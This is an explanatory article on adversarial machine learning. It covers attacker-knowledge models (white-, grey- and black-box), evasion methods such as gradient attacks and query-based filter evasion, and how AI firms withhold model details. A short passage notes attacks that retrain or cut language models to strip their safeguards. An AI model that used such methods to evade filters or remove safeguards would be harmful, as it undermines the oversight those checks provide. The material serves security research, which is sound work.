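# White-box, black-box and zero-knowledge attacks on machine learning, and how attackers adapt when model details are withheld

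## What an attacker can know about a machine learning system

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. Researchers describe attackers by what they want, what they can change and how much they know about the target. The best-known labels refer to the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker, sometimes called a "full knowledge" or "perfect knowledge" attacker, knows everything about the system, including its parameters, design, training data and defences. A black-box attacker knows none of this and can at most send inputs and read the outputs, as any user can. A grey-box attacker knows only some of the components.

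The three labels matter in practice because a developer can withhold information, for example by not publishing its model, but has little control over what attackers want. How much protection withholding information provides depends on what the attacker doesn't know and what they can use instead, and the labels are rather coarse for judging this.

Research on attacks against machine learning predates the current generation of AI. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) point out that researchers were already fooling spam filters in 2004, and complain that many papers date the field from 2014, when image-recognition networks came under attack. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) identify a precursor as early as 1988.

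### Classifiers, gradients and adversarial examples

The simplest target is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. Its developer collects examples with known answers (the training data), decides how to turn each example into numbers (the features) and picks a learning algorithm. The algorithm adjusts internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the program gets most of the training examples right. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, work dating back to 2013) describes a classifier with two categories. The classifier computes a score g(x) for an input x and labels the input legitimate if the score is below zero and malicious otherwise. In a linear classifier the score is a weighted sum, g(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ + b, where w holds one weight per feature and b is a constant.

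A hypothetical detector of malicious PDF files uses only three features: the numbers of scripts (weight 2), embedded files (weight 1) and fonts (weight −0.5), with b = −1. A malicious file with two scripts, one embedded file and two fonts scores 4 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 3, so the detector flags it. The attacker can't delete the scripts, since they do the damage, but can add unused fonts. Each extra font lowers the score by 0.5, so the seventh brings it to −0.5 and the file passes.

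This is an evasion attack, which changes an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output, without changing the model. Poisoning, by contrast, corrupts the model during training. The attacker needed the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the input changes the output fastest. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the list of weights, so it is the same for every input. A neural network passes its input through layers of weighted sums with a non-linear step after each, so its gradient varies from input to input. Anyone who has the parameters can still compute it with backpropagation, which is also used to train the network.

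Biggio and colleagues turn this into a general method. Starting from a malicious sample x⁰, the attacker looks for the x with the lowest score, subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max, where d measures how far the sample has moved and d_max is the largest distance allowed. The attacker takes a small step against the gradient, pulls the sample back if it has moved beyond d_max, and repeats until the score stops falling. Stopping as soon as the sample crosses the threshold would take fewer steps, but the defender could then undo the attack by adjusting the threshold slightly. Descent can also move the sample into regions where the classifier saw little training data and its score means little. Biggio and colleagues therefore add a term that favours samples resembling known legitimate ones. This term matters more when the attacker has limited knowledge and must work from an estimate of g, because the estimate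 is more reliable near those samples.

The same idea produces stranger results with images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a hardly perceptible change to a picture could make a network misclassify it. An input that someone has altered on purpose, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong is an adversarial example. Goodfellow and colleagues, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), then gave a one-step way to make them, the fast gradient sign method:

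η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(w, x, y))

Here J is the model's error on image x with correct answer y, ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the image, and η is the change to add. The attacker keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and shifts every pixel up or down by the same small amount ε. One of the networks tested misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A widely reproduced picture, which appears in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), shows a panda that a network labels a gibbon after a change no viewer would notice.

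An attacker's change to an input doesn't have to be small. Someone attacking an image classifier usually wants the altered image to look normal to people, whereas a malware author needs the file to keep working and may not care what it looks like.

All of these methods need the gradient, and therefore the parameters, but hiding the target's parameters may not stop an attacker. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that an image altered to fool one network could also fool a second network trained on a different part of the data. Because of this effect, called transfer, an attacker can build or borrow a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge of its parameters, and send the resulting input to the hidden target.

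### Knowledge as a list of four components

Biggio and Roli give the most widely used notation for what an attacker knows. They write it as a tuple, θ = (D, X, f, w), where

- D is the training data,
- X is the feature set, meaning how the system turns a real object into numbers,
- f is the learning algorithm, together with the objective it minimises in training,
- w is the set of trained parameters, along with any hyperparameters (settings such as the number of layers, which the developer chooses).

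A hat over a symbol means that the attacker has only a stand-in for that component. The cases then come out as follows.

A white-box attacker has perfect knowledge, written θ_PK = (D, X, f, w), where no component has a hat. Few real attackers know this much, but assuming they do shows how badly the system could perform in the worst case.

In the limited-knowledge, or grey-box, case, the attacker typically knows the features and the kind of algorithm but not the training data or the parameters. They gather similar data, may use the target to label it, and train a substitute model. This case is written θ_LK-SD = (D̂, X, f, ŵ), where SD stands for "surrogate data". If the attacker doesn't know the algorithm, they also choose one, and the case is written θ_LK-SL = (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ), where SL stands for "surrogate learners". This second notation also covers an attacker who knows the algorithm but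 finds it too awkward to attack directly.

With zero knowledge, θ_ZK = (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ), and every component has a hat. This is Biggio and Roli's black-box attacker.

Even a zero-knowledge attacker, as Biggio and Roli define the term, knows what the system is for, as every user does. The attacker can therefore infer that a system that tells animals apart was trained on pictures of animals, and that a system that reads images takes pixels as its input features. The attacker must also have some idea of which changes could affect the system's output. For example, if a malware detector classifies programs by running them and monitoring their behavior, adding code that never executes will not change the result, so an attacker who doesn't know or find out that the detector works this way will waste effort. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi et al., 2019)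 likewise describes a zero-knowledge attacker as having no information about the target except what kind of features it extracts. Knowing the kind of features could be very useful to an attacker, and a developer may find it hard to hide because a product's purpose reveals much of it.

*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) included a fifth entry in the tuple, feedback from the deployed classifier, such as the labels it gives to samples the attacker chooses. The 2017 tuple drops this entry, and queries appear only in the surrounding text, so two attackers with very different access can have the same θ. The 2014 chapter also assumed that even its perfect-knowledge attacker lacked the training data, which the 2017 definition includes. This makes little difference for evasion, because once the model is trained, the gradient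 can be computed from its parameters without the training data.

NIST's definitions, the nearest thing the field has to a standard vocabulary, don't use the tuple. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters. Their definition includes adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence, so white-box knowledge also covers the defences. Biggio and Roli's four components don't include defences, unless one treats them as part of f and w. A black-box attacker in the NIST scheme has minimal knowledge or none, and may or may not be able to query the model. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical because they go through interfaces that exist for normal use.

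Grey-box covers the many remaining cases. Vassilev and colleagues list an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters, and also one who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data. On a strict reading, someone who downloads a model with published weights and unpublished training data is therefore a grey-box attacker, even though they can compute any of its gradients. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025), on systems that recognise radio transmitters by their signals, has one grey-box setting in which the attacker has the model but not its data, and another in which the attacker has the data but not the model's structure. These two settings are probably not equally dangerous.

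Researchers rarely start by assuming an attacker who knows very little because, as Biggio and colleagues warned in the 2014 chapter, a system can look more secure under that assumption, but the extra security depends on secrets that may get out. They accepted that designers might rely on secrets, but wanted them to justify each one and to assume by default that the attacker knows at least the algorithm and the features.

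### Three meanings of "zero-knowledge"

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017), from the same year as *Wild Patterns*, uses "zero-knowledge" in a quite different sense. The paper tests detectors, which are add-on components that try to spot adversarial examples and reject them. Its zero-knowledge attacker may know everything about the classifier F, but doesn't know that a detector D is present and so crafts inputs against F alone.

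A zero-knowledge attacker, who isn't trying to avoid the detector, is useful mainly as a first test. Carlini and Wagner run a strong standard attack on the classifier and check whether the detector notices. Any detector ought to pass this test, but several of the ten they examined did poorly. A detector that fails it will also fail against better-informed attackers. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's parameters and optimises against the classifier and detector together. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how its developer trained it, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data. Carlini and Wagner call this limited-knowledge case the black-box attack, while another 2017 paper uses that term for the zero-knowledge case.

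The origin of the second usage is a little unclear. Carlini and Wagner credit their three settings to earlier work by Biggio and colleagues, apparently the 2013 evasion paper, but that paper defines only perfect and limited knowledge.

Later authors have taken up both senses and sometimes crossed them. *ATHENA* (2020), which proposes a defence built from many weak ones, is explicit that its zero-knowledge attacker has the exact architecture and parameters of the undefended model. Its black-box attacker knows that a defence exists but has no knowledge of the defended ensemble. Elsewhere the attacker who has the classifier and is ignorant of the defence goes by other names:

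- "black-box" in *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022), and again in *Keep It Real* (2025), where this attacker may use the classifier's gradients;
- "grey-box" in *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* (2020);
- "static", or "partial white-box", in *AuxBlocks* (2019).

*Divided We Fall* (2025) merges the two senses by defining a black-box attacker as one who knows neither the model nor whether any defence is present. A defence can then be called "robust to black-box attacks" even if nobody has tested it against an attacker who knows about it. *AuxBlocks* separates the two most clearly, in a small table with one column for knowledge of the original model and another for knowledge of the defence.

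The third meaning comes from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof is a procedure by which one party convinces another that a statement is true while revealing nothing beyond its truth. For example, someone can prove that they know a password without disclosing it. The proof guarantees a limit on what the other party learns, whereas in the attack literature "zero-knowledge" describes only what the attacker lacks at the start, which they may later learn.

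### What the black-box label leaves out

"Black-box" covers attackers with very different chances of success, even leaving aside the question of defences. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a survey format in security research), Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) sort black-box attacks on image classifiers along four axes, two concerning access to the target and two concerning the attacker's own data.

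The first axis is whether the attacker can query the target before the real attempt. Someone writing malware to get past a particular company's scanner may be unable to test it on that scanner. This is the no-query setting, which Suya and colleagues consider the hardest. Biggio and Roli's term "zero knowledge" is an awkward fit for it, because many authors tie that term to querying. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), for example, reports that it typically implies an attacker who can query the system for labels and scores. A service that allows queries may limit their rate, charge for each one or flag suspicious use. Access is least restricted when the model runs on the attacker's own machine inside a secure enclave, hardware that keeps the parameters encrypted. The attacker can then query the model without limit, though they still can't read its weights.

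Attackers also differ in how much detail they see in the system's answers. A service may return only its verdict, the confidence scores for its top few labels, or the scores for every label. Vassilev and colleagues similarly distinguish score-based attacks, which use the numerical confidences, from decision-based attacks, which use only the final label. With the invented PDF detector, an attacker who sees the score can add one font, watch the score fall from 3 to 2.5, and learn the weight on fonts from that single comparison. An attacker who sees only "malicious" or "legitimate" can add six fonts, one at a time, and get the same answer every time. The answer changes only with the seventh font, and many attackers would have given up on fonts by then.

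The other two axes are the quality and the quantity of the attacker's data. Quality is how much the data overlaps with the distribution behind the target's training data, and the overlap can be absent, partial or complete. Quantity is whether there is enough data to train a useful substitute model. Suya and colleagues set no threshold for this because it depends on the application. High-quality data may be scarce, as when someone attacking a face recognition system has only a handful of photographs taken under the right conditions. Someone attacking a medical image classifier might instead have all of ImageNet, a huge public collection of everyday pictures, but no medical scans.

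An attacker with no data can still download a ready-made model that someone else trained on data much like the target's, and benefit from that similarity without ever seeing the data. Suya and colleagues count such an attacker as having high-quality data in zero quantity, which seems right. Part of what one developer withholds may therefore already be available from another.

Combining the four kinds of access with the six kinds of data gives 24 black-box settings, and published attacks are concentrated in a few of them. Withholding a model's parameters leaves an attacker in one of these settings. Which one depends on the provider's other choices, such as whether the service returns scores and how many queries it allows, and on what the attacker can find elsewhere.

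An attacker can learn more about a model over time. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a survey, treats knowledge as something that one attack produces and the next uses. An attacker who queries a model in search of an adversarial example usually discards the failed attempts. Those queries and the model's answers are useful data for a second attacker who wants to train a copy of the model, and the two could trade data or split the cost of the queries. Model extraction is the recovery of a hidden model's parameters, properties or behaviour from its outputs. An attacker who succeeds has a good substitute for the model and can run white-box attacks on the substitute.

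The settings below describe what an attacker starts with. In the black-box rows, the attacker also knows the task and roughly what kind of data the system uses, following Biggio and Roli's caveat.

| Setting | What the attacker knows | What the attacker can ask | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Parameters, architecture, training data and defences | Anything, on their own copy | A developer testing its own system against the worst case |
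| Grey-box, data hidden | Architecture and parameters, but not the training data | Anything, on their own copy | A downloaded model with published weights |
| Grey-box, parameters hidden | Features and kind of algorithm | Sometimes labels for their own samples | A malware detector of known design |
| Unaware of the defence ("zero-knowledge" in Carlini and Wagner's sense) | The classifier, but not that a detector guards it | Anything of the classifier, nothing of the detector | The first test of a new detector |
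| Black-box, score-based ("zero-knowledge" in Biggio and Roli's sense) | No exact component | Queries that return some or all confidence scores | An image-labelling service such as Google's Cloud Vision |
| Black-box, decision-based (same sense) | No exact component | Queries that return only a verdict | A face recognition service that answers "match" or "mismatch" |
| Black-box, unlimited queries (same sense) | No exact component | As many queries as they like, often with full scores | An encrypted model in a secure enclave on the attacker's machine |
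| Black-box, no-query | No exact component | Nothing before the real attempt | Malware aimed at a scanner the attacker cannot reach |

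## What companies withhold, and whether it turned attackers to black-box methods

In the 2010s, companies were already keeping their models on their own servers through cloud prediction services such as Google's Cloud Vision, which accepted an image and returned labels. A company that charges by the query has a commercial reason to withhold its model, since a customer with a copy could stop paying.

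Security is another reason to withhold model details. *Security and Privacy*, a textbook chapter on software that uses machine learning, gives the example of a site that screens uploaded images for calls to violence. A user who knew how the screening model worked could craft an image that it would just barely permit. The chapter therefore recommends keeping secret both the model and the exact prompt for the language model that checks any text in the image. It also recommends limiting the number of queries and withholding precise confidence scores. These measures make an attack harder, but the chapter doesn't claim that they prevent one.

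Developers of large language models, which are programs that learn to continue a text, have usually had other dangers in mind.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it would withhold the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights, and publish only a much smaller version and a technical paper. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with fake posts, and automate spam and phishing.

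The people OpenAI was worried about would have committed these abuses by using GPT-2 for what it does well, writing plausible text, rather than by fooling it. Withholding the weights was a way to keep a tool from them and had little to do with evasion.

OpenAI disclosed much of the design, including the number of parameters, the size of the training set (40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages) and the rule for choosing pages, which was that a Reddit post with at least three points had linked to them. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit who would do so first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. In May 2019 it released a version with 345 million parameters, noting that many others could already train something comparable, and shared the two larger versions with selected partners. Solaiman (2019), in *Release Strategies and the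 Social Impacts of Language Models*, says this staged release was meant to leave time between model sizes to analyse risks and benefits.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model but objected to how it did so, especially to its hinting at dangers without backing them up.

Four years later OpenAI disclosed far less. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a Transformer (the usual neural-network design for language) that learned from public and licensed data and was then adjusted using human feedback. The report omits the model's size and the rest of its architecture, the hardware, the amount of computation, how the dataset was built and the training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" but did not say which reason applied to which omission.

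The two reasons, competition and safety, probably don't apply equally to every withheld detail. OpenAI published GPT-2's parameter count even while it was worried about misuse. A parameter count helps a rival plan its next model more than it helps an attacker fool the existing one. Details of the training method are a harder case because they could help both a rival and someone building a dangerous model. OpenAI planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against scientific openness, so it evidently considered the balance unsettled.

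Companies can also restrict what a running service returns. A language model computes a probability for every possible next word, and a provider can return all of these probabilities, a few of them or only the finished text. An attacker who gets only text lacks the probabilities that a score-based attack needs. Some providers narrowed their interfaces after researchers used them to extract hidden parameters. The security reason is clearer here than in most cases, although the parameters are also commercial property. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a provider can hide that text too. It might do so to keep rivals from training models on the reasoning, or to keep attackers from searching it for signs of how the model treats suspicious requests.

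A limited release goes further by restricting who can query the model. Google, for example, describes testing a model internally, then with trusted outsiders, then with a small share of its users. Until the general launch, outsiders who are not among the chosen testers can't query the model, which puts them in the no-query setting.

### How much companies disclose

The most systematic record of what companies withhold is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a group of academic researchers has published since 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others build on. In the third and latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power; 30 concern the model and its release; and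 36 concern its use after release.

Seven companies filed reports on their own practices. For the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent. Two people independently scored each of the 1,300 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 89.4%. The companies could then respond, and their clarifications raised the average score by almost ten points.

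The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. The table below lists the results that matter most to an attacker.

| What an attacker might want | What the 13 companies disclosed, according to Wan and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Weights | Five publish them (AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta) |
| Detailed architecture | Five describe it |
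| Any of four kinds of model information, including size and architecture | Six score nothing (Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI) |
| Training data: size, languages, subjects, access, how to replicate it | Eight disclose none of these |
| Code to train and run the model | Only IBM releases it |
| Defences built into the model after its main training | Eight list them, and three report how well they work |

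Companies say a fair amount about their defences, but many keep the model's basic design secret. If the main purpose of secrecy were to stop people from evading the defences, one would expect almost the reverse.

Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that companies may see their computing resources as a competitive advantage. Reporting a model's risks could also invite lawsuits from people the model harms. These explanations come from the researchers rather than the companies. They also don't account for IBM, which operates in the same market and earned every point for data and computing resources. Wan and colleagues conclude that much of the variation between companies reflects each company's own choice.

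One indicator is also a small test of the security argument. It covers how a company prevents theft of its weights, a subject where disclosure might plausibly help a thief. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed enough to earn the point, including Anthropic and Google, which had both cited security as a reason for not disclosing other things.

The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, but this finding is less solid than it looks because Wan and colleagues rewrote the test between the two editions. They kept only nine indicators unchanged, added 55 new ones, and deliberately made several of the old ones stricter. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (October 2026), a Brazilian news report, advises caution for this reason.

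The set of companies changed too. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, lists four new companies, with scores of 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49. The share of contacted companies that participated also fell from 74% to 30%, and companies that write their own reports tend to score higher.

Still, some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its total score was among the highest.

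The index measures how open a company is with the public, which is a poor guide to how exposed its models are to attack. Writer, which sells language models to businesses, is one of the three top scorers but doesn't publish its models' weights. DeepSeek scores 32, but anyone can download its model and compute as many gradients as they like.

### What stays public

API access was the most common form of release among the notable models of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), a summary of Stanford's 2026 AI Index. An API is an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to the provider's model.

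Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, remain close behind closed ones. The September edition of Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives two estimates of the gap. The first uses measurements by METR, a research organisation that rates models by the length of task they can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Mozilla's fit to these data puts open models about 4.4 months behind. On the same fit, closed models double their task length every 5.5 months, so the best closed model can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long as the best open one can. The second estimate, about four months, comes from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single capability index.

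METR and Epoch collected the underlying data, which reduces the concern that Mozilla, a campaigner for open software, might favor open models. The two estimates also agree well. The gap varies over time, however. Epoch's index had the best open model five points behind on 1 September 2026, against an average of eight, and Mozilla notes that the gap resets with every round of releases.

Mozilla examined 16 notable open model releases and found that none came with a full account of its training data. This hardly matters for evasion attacks, because anyone who downloads a model has its parameters.

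How much the four-month lag matters to an attacker depends on their goal. Someone who wants a model to write phishing messages doesn't need to attack a closed service if an open model will soon do the job as well. OpenAI feared this kind of misuse in 2019, and withholding a model delays it for roughly as long as competitors need to catch up. Someone who wants to get past a particular company's filter can't simply wait for an equally capable open model. They need a substitute that makes similar mistakes to the hidden model, and two models with equal test scores may make different mistakes.

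### Did withholding turn attackers to black-box methods?

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's weights, so an ordinary outsider who attacks GPT-4 must send it queries or practise on a substitute model. In this narrow sense, withholding forces such attackers to use black-box methods. The broader claim, which needs testing, is that withholding changed what attackers do in general, so that people who would otherwise have computed gradients used queries and transfer attacks instead.

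The best evidence that secrecy turned attackers to black-box methods is researchers' own explanations. Lin, Dang and colleagues (2021), in *ML Attack Models*, call black-box attacks more practical because essential information about a model is often confidential. The NIST terminology report gives a related reason, that such attacks go through interfaces built for normal use. Research on black-box attacks has also grown. By 2021 Lin and colleagues could divide them into three established families (transfer, score-based and decision-based), and by 2023 Suya and colleagues had enough published attacks to sort them along four axes. The spread of commercial models with undisclosed details probably contributed to this growth, since researchers like to show that their attacks work on products people use.

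The order of events fits less well with the claim that withholding model details turned attackers to black-box methods. By the early 2000s, spammers were already getting past filters without access to their internals. This didn't require a policy of secrecy, because outsiders ordinarily don't know a filter's parameters. Most attackers start with black-box methods, and the white-box attacker is largely a creation of researchers, who control both the model and the attack in their experiments.

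Transfer came out of white-box work. Szegedy and colleagues discovered it in 2013 on networks they had trained themselves, and Biggio and colleagues used substitute models in attacks the same year. The method could not have originated as a response to language-model companies, because both papers appeared more than five years before OpenAI withheld GPT-2. Prediction services that hid their models did exist in 2013, however, and could have influenced it.

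White-box research didn't stop either. Lin and colleagues call black-box attacks more practical but note that white-box attacks are more numerous, and their chapter describes eight of them. Open models have since given researchers new white-box attacks to study. Rando, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point to attacks that retrain a language model or cut parts out of it to remove its safeguards. These attacks require the weights because they edit the network directly. Researchers may also prefer white-box tests even when the real target's details are secret, because those details can leak.

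Attackers also moved from images to text at about the same time, which is perhaps the most serious difficulty for the causal claim. An attacker can use a gradient directly on an image by making pixels slightly brighter or darker. Words can't be adjusted by small amounts in this way, and Rando and colleagues report that gradient methods work less well on text as a result. They add that people writing prompts by hand still outperform automated attacks at finding the worst inputs. Even someone with full access to a language model's weights might therefore write prompts by hand instead of using gradients. When the same person does this with a hidden model, it's hard to say how much of that choice is due to the hiding.

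Nearly all of this evidence, on both sides, concerns people who publish papers, so a rise in papers on query attacks is weak evidence about crime. *Security and Privacy* describes spammers as working mostly by trial and error, misspelling suspicious words and adding innocent ones, and attributes essentially all the sophisticated attacks on specific models to academics. Academics choose a method partly because it's new and will interest reviewers, while criminals want something that works this week at low cost and may never have considered computing a gradient.

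Company documents can't show whether withholding model details changed how attackers worked. They record what a company withheld, when it did so and the reason it gave publicly. Showing an effect would take a record of what attackers were doing before and after a company closed a model, or a comparison of attacks on two similar products, one open and one closed. OpenAI's announcements about GPT-2 don't describe how anyone attacked a hidden system. The release might have allowed such a comparison, since OpenAI published the model in stages and listed evidence of use in the wild among the things it considered, but the company was watching for misuse of text the model generated.

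Withholding model details determines which methods can work against a given closed model, and it has probably influenced some academic research. These documents contain no good evidence that it changed how criminals attack models, and many criminals seem to have worked without those details all along.

### The cost to outside researchers

Withholding model details also makes it harder to find out whether doing so protects the model. Rando and colleagues complain that many influential language models are closed and that their providers update them silently, so researchers often can't tell which version they have tested. The service may also include hidden filters that check the input before it reaches the model and others that check the answer. If an attack fails, the model or any of the filters could have stopped it.

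Suppose a team publishes an attack on a commercial service, and a second team tries it six months later without success. The provider may have trained a more robust model, or it may have added a filter that recognises little beyond the published examples. The second team can't tell which, because it sees the same refusals in both cases. Rando and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to reproduce results or make meaningful comparisons under these conditions.

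The transparency index gives a slightly more favourable picture. Wan and colleagues found that all 13 companies publish a log of changes to their models, but six don't disclose how they number and retire versions. A log of model releases also may not mention a new filter. Only IBM published a risk evaluation with the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat it, and no company did so for its defences. Five companies offer researchers free query credits, which lowers the cost of an experiment but doesn't stop the system from changing while the experiment is under way.

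Downloaded weights avoid the problem because a researcher's copy doesn't change. Researchers who need repeatable results therefore have a good reason to work on open models, but their findings may not hold for the closed systems that more people use.

Silent updates to a service may hinder the people measuring its weaknesses more than the people exploiting them. Researchers need results that someone else can check, while an attacker only needs an input that works now and can look for another if the provider changes the service.

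## What proofs say about attacking with missing information

If a filter is simple enough, we can calculate exactly how much missing information hinders an attacker. For example, an invented spam filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights in a message and flags any total of 2 or more. "Free" weighs 2 and "pills" weighs 3, so "free pills" scores 5. A spammer can add words from a list of 1,000 candidates. Twenty of these are good words, which are typical of legitimate mail and weigh −1.75 each, and the other 980 weigh 0. Adding one good word lowers the score to 3.25, which is still too high. Adding a second lowers it to 1.5, and the message passes.

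A white-box attacker reads two good words off the list of weights and needs no queries.

A black-box attacker who sees only verdicts has to send test messages. The attacker adds candidate words to "free" one at a time, in random order. "Free" on its own scores exactly 2, so one good word lowers the score to 0.25 and changes the verdict. Testing single words on "free pills" would be useless, because the filter flags that message with or without one good word. The 20 good words divide the list into 21 stretches of equal average length, so the attacker finds the first after 1,001/21 ≈ 48 queries on average and the second after 2 × 1,001/21 ≈ 95.

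In the no-query setting the spammer can only guess. There are 1,000 × 999/2 = 499,500 possible pairs of words, and 20 × 19/2 = 190 of them consist of two good words, so a random pair works about once in 2,630 tries. The odds improve a lot if the spammer adds 100 random words:

- P(no good word) = C(980, 100)/C(1,000, 100) ≈ 11.9%
- P(exactly one) = 20 × C(980, 99)/C(1,000, 100) ≈ 27.0%
- P(two or more) ≈ 100% − 11.9% − 27.0% ≈ 61%

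Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. Adding all 1,000 words would work every time, but hardly anyone would read the result. Any measure of an attack's difficulty therefore has to include how much the attacker changes the text as well as the number of queries.

The figure of 95 queries also comes from an inefficient method. The attacker could instead add 500 candidates, half the list, to "free" at once. If the message passes, that half contains a good word, and if not, the other half does. Ten halvings find one good word and ten more find another, for a total of 20 queries. A defender who counted on 95 would overestimate the protection almost fivefold.

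Theorists prove upper and lower bounds on the number of queries an attacker needs. An upper bound gives a method that always succeeds within some number of queries. A lower bound shows that no method, including any not yet invented, can succeed with fewer than some number, so only a lower bound can show that withholding information protects a system.

### Filtering as a game

In the earliest analysis, the attacker had all the information. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), which Biggio and Roli regard as the first major work in the field, treated spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The spammer gains something for each spam message that gets through and loses something for each change made to disguise it, so a disguise is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds the loss. Both players know each other's gains and losses, and the spammer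 also knows the filter's model. Dalvi and colleagues admitted that such complete knowledge was unlikely in practice, but thought each side could make a rough guess.

The filter is a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up how strongly each word suggests spam. Even for a white-box attacker, finding the smallest change that gets a message under the threshold is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. This gave the filter little protection, because after rounding the scores to whole numbers, the spammer could compute a disguise in about half a second per message in the slowest scenario.

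Dalvi and colleagues tested the game on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages before the attack, and all 481 once the spammer could add up to 20 words. A filter designed to anticipate the disguises missed only 93. When the spammer swapped words for synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the second filter missed 164. The second filter's improvement depended on having the spammer's costs and assuming that the spammer would play optimally, but a real defender doesn't know these things either.

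The paper also proves that the game always has an equilibrium if every change to a message either costs one unit or is impossible. In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Calculating it requires the exact probability of every possible message, which neither side has. Without that restriction on costs, the calculation is generally infeasible because there are so many strategies. With just ten yes-or-no features, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible messages and 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to classify them.

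### Finding a cheap disguise with queries

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the filter. Their attacker has an ideal message xᵃ, such as the best sales pitch, and pays for departing from it:

a(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

where aᵢ is the price of changing feature i by one unit. The attacker knows the features, can submit any combination of feature values, and sees only verdicts. They start with one message that the filter flags and one that it passes. The aim is to find a passing message at close to the minimum cost, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the classifier's description. Growth like n² qualifies, and growth like 2ⁿ doesn't.

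For linear classifiers with continuous features, Lowd and Meek proved that the attacker can get as close to the minimum as they like. The attacker starts with the flagged message and changes its features one by one to match the passing one until the verdict flips, which shows that the last feature changed carries weight. A binary search on that feature finds a point almost exactly on the boundary, much like "free" with its score of exactly 2. From there, the attacker measures how far each other feature has to move before the verdict flips, which gives its relative weight. Finally, the attacker returns to the ideal message and changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost.

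Words that are either present or absent don't allow such small steps. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the verdict is then NP-complete, so learning the whole filter may be infeasible. The attacker can evade the filter without learning it. They start from the passing message and keep removing differences from the ideal one, or replacing two differences with one, as long as the message still passes. When no such improvement is left, the message has at most twice the minimum number of changes, provided that all changes count equally. In the word filter the minimum is two, so the method needs at most four. In trials on real spam filters, it did better than this guarantee. Secrecy can therefore make a filter's weights hard to learn without making the filter equally hard to evade.

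The search is hard for some classifiers. Lowd and Meek describe one that passes only two exact messages. If the attacker has one and doesn't know the other, which is closer to what they want to send, each wrong guess eliminates only one possibility. With 50 yes-or-no features there are about 10¹⁵ possible messages, so the attacker is in effect guessing a password. A mail filter can't work like this because it has to let through an enormous variety of legitimate mail.

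*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the result to classifiers whose flagged inputs or passing inputs form a convex set. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. These classifiers include linear classifiers and many anomaly detectors, such as one that passes everything inside a sphere around normal behaviour. The attacker knows the type of classifier but not the particular one.

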